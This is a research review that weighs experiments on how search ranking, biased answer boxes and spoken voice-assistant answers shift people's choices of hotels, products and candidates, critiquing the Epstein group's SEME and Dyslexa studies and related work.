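None of the students in Joachims and colleagues' experiment suspected that anyone had altered the results, even though some of them saw the results in reverse order. They did skip some poor links at the top, as did the German students, but they rejected those links for looking irrelevant, without asking why the search engine had put them there, so this isn't discounting in the sense used here. Checking for relevance won't help much if a manipulator puts a relevant, well-written page at the top.

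People may partly discount rank when warned about bias. In 2017, Epstein and colleagues found that alerts about biased results made people click more on lower links and reduced the search engine manipulation effect. But the effect disappeared completely only when the researchers alternated results from the two sides.

Without an alert, people have little reason to doubt a high rank, because it is usually a good sign. Someone who routinely distrusted the top result would waste a lot of time.

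### Do everyday searches train people to trust the top result?

Epstein argues that this daily usefulness makes SEME so large through operant conditioning, in which a reward makes a behaviour more frequent. In his account, each correct answer rewards the click on the top result, and the habit extends to questions with no single right answer, such as whom to vote for or where to eat.

Epstein, Lothringer and Zankich set out this account in a paper attached to the 2023 Senate testimony. They point out that other order effects are smaller, citing research that a candidate listed first on the ballot gains 3% to 15%. But conditioning may not be necessary to explain the difference, because a ballot shows only names, while the order of search results affects which arguments people read.

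The paper also states that 86% of searches are for simple facts. That figure comes from a list of the 100 most common search terms, such as "news" and "speed test", many of which people type to reach a website. Rarer searches may differ, so the figure shouldn't be applied to searches in general. But the argument depends only on simple-fact searches being very common, which they clearly are.

To test the account, the researchers had 551 American voters do five factual searches on Kadoodle before a standard SEME experiment. Each search had 12 results. The answer was always in the top result for the "High-Trust" group, but could be anywhere except the top two for the "Low-Trust" group. Everyone then searched for information about David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates for prime minister in the 2015 British election. The results they saw favoured one of the candidates or neither.

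The VMP was 34.6% in the High-Trust group and 17.1% in the Low-Trust group. People in the Low-Trust group also spent more than twice as long on web pages linked from results beyond the first screen (51 seconds against 20). Five searches seem to have been enough to change where people looked and to halve the effect of the bias.

However, these figures include only people who answered all five factual questions correctly: 255 of the 312 in the High-Trust group but only 100 of the 239 in the Low-Trust group, whose task was harder. Those who remained in the Low-Trust group may have been more patient or better at searching, and might have read further down the list even without training. This selection undoes much of the benefit of assigning people to groups at random.

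The Low-Trust result also depends on very few people, since the paper's statistics imply that the 17.1% is a net gain of about six voters. When participants instead rated their preference on an 11-point scale, the High-Trust group moved 1.6 points towards the favoured candidate and the Low-Trust group moved 1.2, a difference that was not statistically significant. An earlier conference abstract, *Why Is the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME) So Large?* (Epstein and Robertson, 2016), reported a bigger gap, of 44.2% against 17.1%.

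Even if the difference is real, it may not show that years of conditioning cause SEME. The experiment had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the High-Trust searches had any effect. After five bad searches, the Low-Trust group may also have sensibly concluded that Kadoodle was a poor search engine whose top results weren't worth much, without losing trust in Google.

The experiment is still useful evidence that people's trust in rank depends on how well it has worked for them recently. The different setting may explain why Ursu concluded instead that people click near the top to save effort. A hotel list shows prices, stars and review scores, so shoppers can form their own expectations before they click. Someone looking up an unfamiliar politician has much less information and may rely more on the order.

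### What would conditioning predict for an assistant with no ranks?

The conditioning paper makes no prediction about spoken recommendations, and its theory could support two. If people have learned only that the top of a list is best, the habit should not affect a spoken answer, because there is no list. Any influence the assistant had would need another explanation.

But people may instead have learned to trust a source that keeps being right. The paper quotes the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wrote that listeners judge a response by how far similar ones from the same speaker "have proved useful in the past". On this view, people who find an assistant right about the weather and the capital of Lesotho would also trust its opinion of the Bellevue. Because this trust would come from the assistant's own record, the assistant could influence someone who has never used a search engine.

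An experimenter could easily test the second prediction by having an assistant answer five factual questions, correctly for one group and wrongly for another, and then recommend the same hotel to both. If trust in the source matters, fewer people in the group given wrong answers should choose the hotel. If people take the recommendation mainly to avoid the effort of asking for another, the wrong answers should make much less difference.

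## What changes when one spoken recommendation replaces a list?

A top place on a results page can win customers for the Bellevue in several ways, some of which disappear when an assistant just says "Try the Bellevue." The table lists five ways a search engine or an assistant can influence a choice.

| Route | On a results page | In a single spoken recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the top | Travellers see the Bellevue first and may never reach the Station Hotel | There is no top or bottom |
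| Inference from rank | Travellers assume that better hotels rank higher | The listener hears no rank |
| Exclusion | Affects only hotels missing from the results | Affects every hotel but the Bellevue, unless the traveller asks for more |
| Wording | Each hotel has its own description | The assistant's description is all the traveller hears |
| Endorsement | Weak, because the engine lists many hotels | Strong, because the assistant picks one |

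The SEME experiments changed only the order of search results, so the effect must work through which results people notice and what they infer from rank. Both mechanisms need a list. A single spoken recommendation removes them and leaves out the other options almost completely, but it can still influence the listener through its wording and the assistant's endorsement.

### How strong are the routes that remain?

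Leaving out the other options could strongly affect opinions if, as Draws and colleagues suggest, search rank changes opinions mainly by determining what people read. But one sentence about a hotel or a candidate contains much less persuasive material than the several articles a searcher might open.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested the content and position of AI summaries separately. They showed 2,004 people mock search results pages on four debated health topics. Some pages had no summary. Others had an AI-written summary that stressed either benefits or harms and appeared either at the top or in the middle of the page.

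The summaries moved attitudes in the direction of their bias by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries placed at the top moved attitudes further than those in the middle. The difference was 0.17 standard deviations for summaries that stressed harms, which was statistically significant, and 0.10 for those that stressed benefits, which was not. Position had no significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. The summary's content mattered more than its position, which suggests that a biased answer could still persuade people without a list around it.

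An AI's tone can influence users as well as the content of its answers. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, a political science preprint, describes an experiment on ranked-choice voting that varied the bias of the information and how much the AI flattered the user. It reports a strong effect of biased information and a smaller, separate effect of flattery.

A spoken recommendation is a stronger endorsement than a search result because the assistant makes the recommendation itself. On a results page, a travel magazine might recommend the Bellevue, while the search engine only links to the magazine. Natale and Cooke point out that an assistant repeats text from Wikipedia in its own voice, which can hide the source, and that people's trust in Google may extend to what Google Assistant tells them.

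By mentioning a product's rank, an assistant can also let listeners draw inferences from rank again, as they could with a list. In *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022), a program asked Alexa to buy 1,000 products from Amazon's Indian store and ran the same searches on the website at the same time. Alexa added one product to the shopping cart each time, calling 662 of them "Amazon's Choice" and 251 "a top result".

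The researchers also asked 100 people where they would expect "a top result" to appear on the website. The product's actual position didn't match their expectations in 81% of cases. In 68% of all searches, the website ranked at least one other product above Alexa's choice. This doesn't prove Alexa chose badly, since the website's order may have its own biases. But when the researchers took 30 searches in which Alexa's choice differed from the website's top result and asked people which they would buy, people preferred the website's 73% of the time, though someone who only hears "a top result" can't compare the two.

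### How many people would have to accept the recommendation?

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when a spoken recommendation would beat a top rank. Suppose 10% of travellers choose the Bellevue when its position gives it no advantage, and 30% choose it when it is at the top of the page. Now an assistant recommends it. A share *a* of travellers accept outright, and the rest choose the Bellevue at its ordinary rate *s*:

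total share = a + (1 − a)s

If *s* is 10%, the total exceeds the 30% of travellers that the top rank gave the Bellevue only if *a* is more than about 22%. Out of 100 travellers, 22 accept immediately and about 8 of the other 78 choose the Bellevue anyway, which makes 30. If the top rank gave the Bellevue 50% of travellers, more than about 44% would have to accept immediately.

The model probably overestimates how many travellers would choose the Bellevue on the assistant's recommendation. Those who would have chosen it anyway are likely to be the quickest to say yes, so fewer than 10% of those who first turn it down would go on to choose it. People who have asked "What else is there?" may also be unlikely to return to a hotel they turned down. If none of them do, the total is *a*, and acceptance must exceed 30% for the assistant to beat the top rank.

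To use the model, researchers would have to measure four things, with the same hotels and similar people:

- how many choose the Bellevue from a list in random order
- how many choose it when it is at the top of the list
- how many accept it outright when the assistant recommends it
- how many turn it down at first but choose it later.

Mari, Mandelli and Algesheimer (2025), in *AI-Assisted Shopping on Voice Assistants*, measured the third of these for batteries. Over Zoom, 484 people bought a pack through an Alexa device in the researcher's room. The researchers randomly assigned the brand (Amazon Basics or Duracell) and price (4.95 or 6.95 Swiss francs) of Alexa's first offer. Anyone who said no heard another offer, drawn at random from 35 brands and five prices.

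About half of the participants accepted the first offer. People who first heard the higher price were also more likely to choose a pack at that price. Half is well above the 22% or 30% in the example, but the study had no group that chose from a list, so it can't show whether being Alexa's first offer helped a brand more than ranking first in a list would have. Most participants had rarely or never used a home voice assistant. They also received 15 francs for taking part and could keep the batteries, so they may have cared less about the price than ordinary shoppers.

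### Why might people refuse the only option?

People sometimes reject a product because it is the only one on offer. *Single-Option Aversion* (Mochon, 2013) found in a series of laboratory experiments that seeing a single option made people want to search for more, so a product could sell better next to a competitor than alone. A University of Chicago press release, *Why are consumers less likely to buy a product* (2013), gives the example of a shopper who would buy a Sony DVD player only if another model were also available.

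Mochon's results suggest that a second product helps for some reason other than the information it gives shoppers. The reluctance to accept a single option can also last, since people who first saw only one were more likely to keep searching even after others appeared. Fewer travellers would therefore accept the Bellevue outright, and perhaps fewer would come back to it later.

Single-option aversion depends on people wanting to search. Someone choosing a hotel for an anniversary probably wants to compare options, while someone who needs batteries for a remote control may be happy with the first ones Alexa mentions. This may be why Mari and colleagues saw so much acceptance despite Mochon's findings. Nobody seems to have tested single-option aversion with a spoken hotel recommendation, so acceptance rates for batteries are weak evidence of how people would respond to one.

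Hearing more options one at a time may not make people happier. Mogilner, Shiv and Iyengar (2013), in *Eternal Quest for the Best*, found that people were less satisfied with their choice, and less committed to it, when they saw the options one by one instead of all together. People who see all the options at once tend to compare them. In the battery experiment, people who asked to hear more offers were also less satisfied. But they decided how many to hear, so the shoppers who asked for more may already have been harder to please.

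Distrust of algorithms could also make people less likely to accept the recommendation. Allu and Kagan (2026), in *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, cite research showing that people trust algorithms on questions with a checkable answer but resist them on matters of taste. They also cite evidence that people prefer AI advice about practical features and human advice about pleasure. People should therefore be more willing to buy batteries on an assistant's recommendation than to book a romantic weekend. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people also lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make errors, even when it still did better than a human forecaster.

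Bad experiences may also drive people away from voice shopping. Bahadornia and Matt (2026), in *Why Bother About Perceived Unfairness?*, interviewed 25 people about unfair ways of presenting products by voice. The most common responses were that such a service wasn't useful and that they wouldn't use it again. Interviews can't show what people would actually do, but these suggest that a company can push its own products only so far before it loses customers.

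### Why might people accept it anyway?

A default is the option people get unless they choose something else. Defaults are powerful partly because keeping them takes less effort and partly because people read them as endorsements, as Dash and colleagues note. When Alexa puts a product in the cart, that product becomes the default.

Mari and colleagues compare Alexa's offers to a box that is already ticked. The comparison isn't exact, because the shopper has to say "yes" to buy the batteries, just as they have to say "no" to refuse them. But refusing leads to more work, because the shopper then has to listen to and judge another offer, with only about eight seconds to answer, whereas accepting finishes the job.

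Recommendations may also influence people who have no particular reason to trust them. *Beyond Social Influence* reports two online experiments in which 1,280 people made decisions about taking risks or dividing money. Some people received a recommendation based on what most earlier participants had chosen, and others received one that was openly random. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the effects of the two. This suggests that naming an option can influence people even when nobody has endorsed it, so a listener who distrusts an AI assistant might still follow its recommendation. The result doesn't prove that the two kinds of recommendation had equal effects.

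In some settings, people trust algorithms more than they trust other people. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Many of the tasks were estimates and forecasts, which fits the evidence that people are more open to algorithms on factual questions.

Asking for another option is also harder than it seems. Allu and Kagan had residents of New York and New Jersey choose from several thousand real events, with a chance of winning tickets to the one they picked. One group used ordinary filters and a search box, another used an AI chat, and a third had both. People with both valued their chosen event about 22% more than people with only the chat, who spent 26% longer searching than the others.

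Allu and Kagan attribute the poor results to two problems. Without a menu, people asked only for the kinds of events they already had in mind, and some asked for kinds that weren't available. They also put their effort into writing requests, so they often took one of the first suggestions without looking closely at the rest. People who wanted a particular artist, venue or team did just as well with the chat, and newer AI models didn't improve the results.

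These people typed their requests and could see several suggestions on a screen. Asking a speaker "What else?" takes less effort than typing, so fatigue may matter less with voice. But a traveller who doesn't know that the town has a converted lighthouse won't think to ask for it, and a voice assistant gives even less idea of what is available than a screen does.

### Does it matter that the recommendation is spoken?

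Much of this would also apply to a single written recommendation. To find out what speech adds, researchers have to give people the same words in spoken and written form. Mariadassou, Bechler and Levav did this in five experiments with 6,103 people, recommending products such as brownies, blenders and beer. Reese (2023) reports in *Effective Recommendations Are Better Heard Than Seen* that people followed spoken recommendations more often than written ones. The effect was small but consistent.

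The researchers think speech works better because it vanishes, which makes people feel they must act quickly. To test this, they showed people a written recommendation in which each word disappeared soon after it appeared. People followed it as often as the spoken version. The messages were short and people chose soon after hearing them, so speech's advantage might not last if a traveller waited until the evening to book.

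Trust in the speaker doesn't seem to explain the result. Reese reports that people thought human voices sounded more intelligent than artificial ones, but even an artificial voice was more persuasive than text. The kind of voice may still matter. Ji and colleagues cite studies in which people trusted female voices more than male ones and were less likely to act on information from a higher-pitched voice. They also cite evidence that how confident a speaker sounded affected how believable people found the information.

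Speech also makes options harder to compare. Across fifteen experiments in *Not-so Easy Listening* (Munz and Morwitz, 2019), people who heard product information had more trouble telling the options apart than people who read it. Listeners chose recommended products more often, but they also put off choosing more often. Speech could therefore give the Bellevue a larger share of bookings while reducing the number of people who book.

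The main cause was the burden on memory. A reader can look back at the first hotel's price, but a listener has to remember it. Munz and Morwitz found that speech was less likely to affect judgements of a single product than comparisons between several. A single recommendation should therefore strain memory less than a spoken list, so these results may overstate how much speech helps when the assistant names only one hotel.

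The traveller has the same problem when comparing the Bellevue with a hotel they remember from last year. *When a Voice Guides Our Choice* (Munz, 2025) describes newer work by Munz and Morwitz with more than 4,000 people. In one experiment, people wanted to reorder snack bars that were no longer available, and the seller offered a replacement with larger bars, better nutrition and higher ratings. Most people who read the offer accepted it, but those who heard it were significantly less likely to, apparently because they had trouble keeping track of the improvements.

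In a follow-up test, stating the difference directly helped, such as by saying how much more protein the new product had. Wording therefore has more influence in speech than on a page. A company could have its assistant state the comparisons that favour the Bellevue and leave the listener to remember the ones that don't.

By contrast, Park, Han and Sela (2026) found in *Splurging with Alexa* that people were more likely to choose a more expensive upgrade when they used a voice assistant than when they used a screen, mouse or keyboard. They suggest that talking to a voice assistant strains people's ability to process information. This seems to conflict with the snack-bar result, where listeners were less willing to take the better product. A possible explanation is that a premium offer is easy to understand by ear, while the new snack bars seemed better only to someone who remembered the details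 of the old ones.

The evidence on opinions is less clear. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From SERPs to Sound*, had 483 people look at search results and listen to an AI-generated podcast about a debated topic, such as gun control or whether obesity is a disease. People who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more than people who saw the search results first.

This doesn't show that sound is more persuasive than text. The search results always included five items on each side and differed only in their order, while a biased podcast drew mostly on sources from one side. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of sound from the difference between biased ranking and biased content. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier, preliminary comparison of search results and podcasts that found no significant difference in attitude change. A podcast is also a long discussion,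 while an assistant recommending a hotel may say only a sentence. Epstein and colleagues came closer to a single spoken answer in their experiments with a simulated Alexa.

### What happens when the assistant reads out several options?

Some assistants read out two or three hotels, or name another when asked. Order can then matter again, though somewhat differently than on a screen. A listener has to hear the first hotel before reaching the second, rather than being able to skip it as they could on a page. The last hotel may also have an advantage because it is freshest in the listener's memory, whereas few people reach the last result on a page.

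*Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of research on searching through conversation, cites a 2015 study that suggested a possible bias towards both the first and last results read aloud, depending on the kind of question. Ji and colleagues suggest instead that sighted people, who are less used to relying on hearing, may take in only the first few sentences and base their conclusion on those. That would favour the first result but not the last.

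There is little evidence to decide between these possibilities. Ji and colleagues found hardly any research on such biases in voice systems, partly because eye trackers and click records can't show which part of a spoken answer someone is paying attention to. They tried recording brain activity instead but had only preliminary results. In 2024, *Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search*, by Pathiyan Cherumanal, Scholer and colleagues, was still proposing an experiment to study them.

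Shopping data show a simpler advantage for early options. Mari and Algesheimer's *The Role of Trusting Beliefs in Voice Assistants during Voice Shopping* describes an earlier Alexa study in which, according to SwissCognitive (2020), 60% of participants bought the first brand Alexa recommended and 83% bought one of the first three. If everyone stopped listening after choosing a brand, only 17% would have heard a fourth. The top options can therefore draw attention again even without a visible ranking, because most shoppers never hear the later ones.

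## Does one biased spoken answer shift votes?

A single biased spoken answer does shift votes in the laboratory, at least when voters know almost nothing about the candidates. In 2022, Epstein and colleagues published three experiments with 1,736 American voters, two on answer boxes and one on a simulated voice assistant. One spoken answer moved about as many votes as a page of biased search results. But the researchers changed what the assistant said about the candidates, whereas experiments on the search engine manipulation effect changed only the order of the links.

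### What did a biased answer box add to a list?

The first experiment followed the usual SEME procedure, with 421 voters and the Australian candidates Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Everyone searched a list whose order favoured one of the two. About half also saw a box, placed above the list, favouring the same candidate. The pro-Gillard box began "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", and the pro-Abbott box made the same claim for him and called Gillard "clueless about what needs to be done" in education.

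The VMP was 44.1% without a box and 48.7% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. On a scale from −5 (certain to vote for the rival) to +5 (certain to vote for the favoured candidate), people moved by similar amounts, 1.96 points without the box and 1.89 with it. They clicked on fewer results when they had a box, 3.35 on average instead of 4.25.

Epstein and colleagues wondered whether the biased list had already moved everyone it could, so that the box had no one left to shift. That seems unlikely, because the paper's figures imply that 29% of the people without a box still chose the other candidate after searching. The box may have only repeated what people were about to read on the top pages.

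In the second experiment, the researchers balanced the list by alternating pro-Gillard and pro-Abbott pages. Of the 177 participants, 119 saw a biased box above this list and 58 saw no box. The VMP for the box was 38.6%, so one small box looks nearly as powerful as a full page of biased results.

That figure is high partly because the favoured candidates started well behind. Epstein and colleagues don't give the vote counts, but their supplement breaks the VMP down by education, sex, age and ethnicity. All four breakdowns are consistent with 44 of the 119 people choosing the favoured candidate before searching and 61 afterwards, a rise from 37% to 51%. The same 14-point rise from an even split would have given a VMP of only 29%.

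The uneven start also makes it hard to know how much the box contributed. Reading a balanced set of pages may by itself move a lopsided group closer to an even split. In the group with no box, support for Gillard rose 11 points, from 41% to 52%. With 58 people, that rise could easily be chance, or Gillard may have come across better on the pages, but some of the 14-point change might have happened without any box.

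The preference scale is more reassuring because the people who saw a box started almost exactly in the middle, at 0.08. They finished at 0.97, while the group without a box barely moved. The box probably influenced people, though less than the VMP suggests.

In their best-known projection, Epstein and colleagues calculate that biased answers could shift more than 2.9 million votes in a US election with 150 million voters, 10% of them undecided. The calculation assumes that 19.5 of every 100 undecided voters change sides, which is the figure for voters who start evenly split. The net change in the experiment was about 14 in every 100, which would lower the projection to about 2.1 million. The lower figure still depends on every undecided voter receiving answers biased the same way.

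### How did the spoken experiment work?

For the third experiment, the researchers recruited 1,138 American voters and used two candidates from Australia's 2019 election, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. Participants rated their familiarity with both men at barely above 1 on a scale from 1 to 10. They read a biography of about 120 words for each candidate, which covered birthplace, education, family and jobs but no policies. Then they rated the candidates and said who they would vote for.

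Next they saw a picture of a phone and ten written questions. When they clicked on a question, an Alexa simulator called Dyslexa answered it aloud. The researchers randomly assigned people to ask one, four or six questions, and to hear answers that favoured Morrison, Shorten or neither man overall. Afterwards everyone rated the candidates and voted again.

One question was which candidate supported closer ties with the United States. In the pro-Morrison group, Dyslexa replied that Morrison "wants to build a stronger relationship with the United States", while Shorten "wants to continue to increase trade with Russia and China". The pro-Shorten group heard the same reply with the names swapped. Other answers described the favoured candidate as having a plan to forgive student debt without raising taxes, or a brother who had died in an accident caused by a reckless driver.

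Swapping the names was a good way to make the two groups comparable. In the Gillard and Abbott experiments, one candidate might have had better material on the web. Here both candidates got the same material, and five independent raters judged the two sets of answers almost equally biased.

The table shows the main results of the 2022 paper and a 2025 Alexa experiment. The vote shares are calculated from the VMPs, subgroup figures and test statistics in the two papers.

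| What people saw or heard | People | Share choosing the favoured candidate | VMP | Shift in points | Shift on the 11-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased list | 208 | 49% → 71% | 44.1% | 22 | 1.96 |
| Biased list and biased box | 213 | 55% → 82% | 48.7% | 27 | 1.89 |
| Balanced list and biased box | 119 | 37% → 51% | 38.6% | 14 | 0.89 |
| One spoken answer | 142 | 51% → 74% | 43.8% | 23 | 1.09 |
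| Four spoken answers | 153 | 52% → 82% | 59.5% | 31 | 2.42 |
| Six spoken answers | 145 | 52% → 87% | 65.8% | 34 | 2.46 |
| Two spoken answers (2025) | 318 | 46% → 80% | 72.1% | 33 | 2.08 |
| Four spoken answers (2025) | 318 | 46% → 88% | 91.2% | 42 | 2.81 |
| Six spoken answers (2025) | 318 | 46% → 92% | 98.6% | 46 | 3.18 |

After one spoken answer, the vote manipulation power (VMP) was 43.8%. The test statistics imply that 36 of the 142 people switched to the favoured candidate and 4 switched away, so random switching does not explain the shift. The control groups changed by 7% at most.

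More answers had more effect, but each additional answer added less than the first. The shift was 23 points with one answer, 31 with four, and about 35 with six. When the researchers masked the second answer, the VMP was 59.2% for four answers, almost the same as without the mask, and 50.0% for six.

The experiment gives no clear sign that people who have used a voice assistant are easier to sway, as we would expect if people trust an assistant because it has been useful to them before. Among people who heard one answer, the VMP was 37.3% for the 123 who had used a voice assistant and 116.7% for the 19 who had not. Among those who heard six unmasked answers, it was higher for users, at 72.3%, than for the 17 non-users, at 27.3%. The non-user groups are too small for either difference to mean much.

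### Why were the shifts larger in 2025?

Epstein and colleagues used Dyslexa again in their 2025 paper on repeated exposure, with the same candidates, Morrison and Shorten. The 477 participants chose two questions from a list of five, heard the answers and voted. They did this three times with new questions each time, so they voted after hearing two, four and then six answers. The VMP rose from 72.1% to 91.2% and then to 98.6%. Epstein and colleagues call these the largest shifts they had seen in 12 years of such experiments.

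A VMP of 98.6% means the number of people choosing the favoured candidate almost doubled, from 46% of the group to 92%. This left very little room for a fourth round to increase the effect.

The two papers used the same candidates and the same kind of simulator, but their results were surprisingly different. After six answers, the VMP was 65.8% in 2022 and 98.6% in 2025. Some of the new answers attacked the rival instead of praising the favoured candidate, which may have made them more effective. The 2025 participants also went through the same eight questions about the candidates four times, with a pair of slanted answers before each repeat. That could have shown them what the researchers were looking for, or encouraged them to continue in the direction they had started. The 2025 study also excluded anyone who claimed even moderate familiarity with either man, though familiarity was already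 very low in 2022.

Whatever the reason, changes in procedure seem to have shifted the VMP by more than 30 points, so no single figure from these experiments should stand for the power of voice assistants in general.

The 2025 paper also includes the search experiment on Clinton and Trump, where the VMP reached 22.6% after three searches. Comparing this with the 98.6% for Dyslexa can't show whether people are easier to sway by voice, because the two experiments differ in too many ways. In particular, the searchers knew their candidates well, while the people listening to Dyslexa hardly knew theirs, and biased lists also move far more votes when the candidates are unfamiliar.

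### Is one spoken answer as powerful as a page of results?

The 2022 paper allows a better comparison, because its voters knew little about the candidates in either format. One spoken answer shifted votes almost as much as the biased list did (43.8% against 44.1%), even though people heard very little. The reply about the United States is about 30 words long and takes perhaps 15 seconds to say, whereas people with the list searched for more than four minutes on average and opened about four pages.

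On the 11-point preference scale, however, one spoken answer moved people about half as far, by 1.09 points against 1.96. Both results can be true because a vote shows only which side of the middle someone is on. Suppose two people both start at −1, leaning slightly towards Shorten. One hears a spoken answer and moves to +1, and the other reads several articles and moves to +3. Both now vote for Morrison, so the VMP counts them equally, even though the reader has a firmer preference.

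The people who heard one spoken answer already leaned towards the favoured candidate by 0.61 points before hearing it, an unusually large imbalance for randomly assigned groups of this size. They ended at 1.70, not far below the 1.88 of the people who searched, so judged by final scores, the spoken answer looks nearly as strong as the list of search results.

The candidates' ratings help settle this, because people in both experiments began by rating the two candidates about equally. The gap in overall impression between the favoured candidate and the rival widened by about 1.5 points on a 10-point scale after one spoken answer, and by about 2.5 after a biased search. The results for trust and likeability were similar. So the spoken answer probably changed people's feelings a little over half as much as the search results did, while changing just as many votes.

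A weak preference produces the same vote as a strong one. But people who have moved only slightly past the middle may move back when they hear from the other side, and none of these experiments tested this. People who heard four unmasked answers moved 2.42 points, further than people who searched, so the weaker effect on feelings may be due to how much people heard.

These comparisons are between people in separate experiments. Those who heard Dyslexa were older on average (41 versus 35) and judged different politicians, about whom they knew even less. Participants were not randomly assigned to a list or a voice, so the near-identical VMPs could be a coincidence.

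### Do these results show that SEME carries over to speech?

The spoken experiment tested content bias, since it had no ranked results. The researchers changed the facts that the assistant asserted, so one group heard that Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States and the other heard that Shorten did.

The answer boxes were also a form of content bias, although they quoted real web pages. In the second experiment, the list was neutral and only the text of the box differed between the biased groups, so any effect came from the box's text and prominence.

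The biographies contained no policies, so one spoken answer was the only policy information many participants had. This makes the findings less surprising than the comparison with SEME suggests. Someone who wants closer ties with the United States and has just heard that only Morrison supports them has a sensible reason to choose Morrison. The same claim in a leaflet or newspaper might have had the same effect. The experiment had no group that read the answer, so it can't show whether the voice contributed anything.

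Epstein and colleagues treat the answer bot effect as separate from SEME and don't claim that the two share a mechanism. People who noticed the bias also reacted differently to spoken answers than to lists. The experiments do support the broader claim that a company can shift votes through an assistant without any ranking.

Dyslexa never told anyone whom to vote for, so the spoken experiments tested slanted information rather than recommendations. The written boxes, which named the better candidate outright, were closer to "Try the Bellevue." A spoken recommendation might shift votes less if people resent an assistant telling them how to vote, or more if they are glad to have the choice made for them.

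### Would it work outside the laboratory?

The unfamiliar candidates are probably the biggest reason to expect smaller effects in real elections. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were not typical voters. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, the preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, found that biased information from an AI had less effect on people who had already come across the policy.

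The preset questions also made it easier for the assistant to shift votes. Participants could pick the topics they cared about, which probably gave the answers more weight, but they couldn't ask their own questions. Several preset questions invited a one-sided reply, such as which candidate cared most about the elderly. A real user could follow up by asking what Shorten says about the same topic. The researchers also left out divisive subjects such as abortion, which are common in real campaigns, because an answer that attracted some participants would have repelled others.

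Participants may have guessed what the experiment was for. They voted, heard one answer that made one candidate look better, and then voted again. Many people would realise that the answer was supposed to matter, and some would go along with it. A control group doesn't solve this, because people who want to be helpful will move towards whichever candidate their own answers favour. Each person in the one-answer control group also heard a slanted answer, but the candidate it favoured was chosen at random, so movements in opposite directions would have cancelled out.

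The same problem affects SEME experiments, but probably less, because someone who has browsed several pages has had more to think about and the direction of the bias is harder to see. The researchers asked participants whether anything had "bothered" them, which could reveal suspicions about bias but not a wish to please. They could have checked for that by asking people at the end what they thought the study was about.

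Finally, people voted again right after hearing the answers, so these experiments, like the ones on search, can't show how long the effect lasts. One sentence about an unfamiliar politician is easy to forget, and participants who forget it within a week may also forget which candidate it favoured.

### Has anyone outside Epstein's group repeated the experiment?

No outside group appears to have repeated the spoken-answer experiment. The 2022 and 2025 work all comes from Epstein's own institute. The institute reproduced a large shift with a new sample in the later Alexa experiment, but that experiment shares most of the original's weaknesses.

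The closest outside study using audio is the podcast experiment by Wang and colleagues, which measured attitudes to debated topics on a seven-point scale. Among people who heard the podcast first, those whose podcast favoured a view moved 0.64 points further towards it than those who heard a balanced one. Those whose podcast opposed the view moved 0.44 points further away from it than the balanced group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Reordering the search results had no significant effect either way, and the small differences that appeared were in the opposite direction to the bias.

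These results fit the idea that changing what people hear influences them more than changing the order of what they can read. They are not a replication, because people already had views on the topics and nobody voted.

The ranked-choice voting study looked at AI-supported search and a policy, not spoken answers about candidates. People who already trusted AI were less susceptible to the biased content, which fits poorly with the idea that trust makes people vulnerable. Those who believed that machines are generally objective or accurate were more susceptible. If the same is true of voice assistants, asking people whether they trust Alexa may be a poor way to predict who will follow its recommendations.

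Ji and colleagues describe the experiment itself as an essential challenge in research on spoken search, which may help explain why replications are missing.

### What experiment would settle the question?

Researchers would need to give people the same material in different formats. They could start with ten short, true statements about two real candidates, five favouring each, and randomly assign participants to one of three formats:

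- a list of all ten statements, with those favouring one candidate at the top
- only the top statement, shown as a written answer
- only the top statement, in the same words, spoken by an assistant.

Within each format, half of the participants would get material favouring one candidate and half would get material favouring the other. Comparing the written and spoken answers would show the effect of voice, while comparing the list with the written answer would show the effect of removing the alternatives. If the written and spoken answers shifted the same number of votes, speech would explain little of Dyslexa's large effects.

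The experiment would have to be much bigger than the earlier ones. Suppose 74% of people choose the favoured candidate after a spoken answer and 69% do after a list. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 1,300 people in each format, or roughly 3,900 across all three. The one-answer groups in 2022 had 142 people.

It would also help to ask people a week later whom they would vote for, and to repeat the experiment with candidates they already know. Another version could have the assistant recommend a candidate outright, to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a slanted fact.

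Epstein's group has already collected data that could partly answer this question. In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, 365 people in the biased groups used three simulated platforms in random order. They searched a reordered list of results about Morrison and Shorten, heard one spoken answer from Dyslexa, and read a feed of tweets containing one negative news alert about the rival candidate. The vote manipulation power (VMP) was 42.4% after the first platform and 66.7% after the third.

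The published figure for the first platform combines all three, but the order was random, so about 120 people must have started with the list and about 120 with the spoken answer. Reporting those two groups separately would give the first comparison between a biased list and a biased voice with the same candidates and random assignment. The comparison would be rough, because only a gap of about 16 points or more could be detected reliably with groups of that size, and the web pages and spoken answers contained different material.

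## How far do AI chatbots move voters who already know the candidates?

One spoken answer from Epstein's simulated assistant shifted the vote by 23 percentage points, but the voters barely knew the politicians it described. Other researchers have since tested AI chatbots on well-known candidates and found much smaller shifts. In the 2024 US presidential race, a conversation with a chatbot gained the candidate it supported about 2 extra votes in every 100. In Canada the following year, the gain was 5 to 7 votes in every 100.

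### Conversations before three national elections

Those figures come from *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a set of experiments published in Nature. The researchers randomly assigned people to chat in writing with an AI that supported one of the two leading candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Before and after the chat, they rated the candidates on a single scale from 0 (one candidate) to 100 (the other) and said how they would vote if the election were that day.

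The table shows the gaps between people whose chatbots supported opposite sides. The Canadian and Polish gaps are for chatbots that were allowed to use facts and evidence.

| Election | People in the experiment | Gap on the 100-point scale | Gap in votes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
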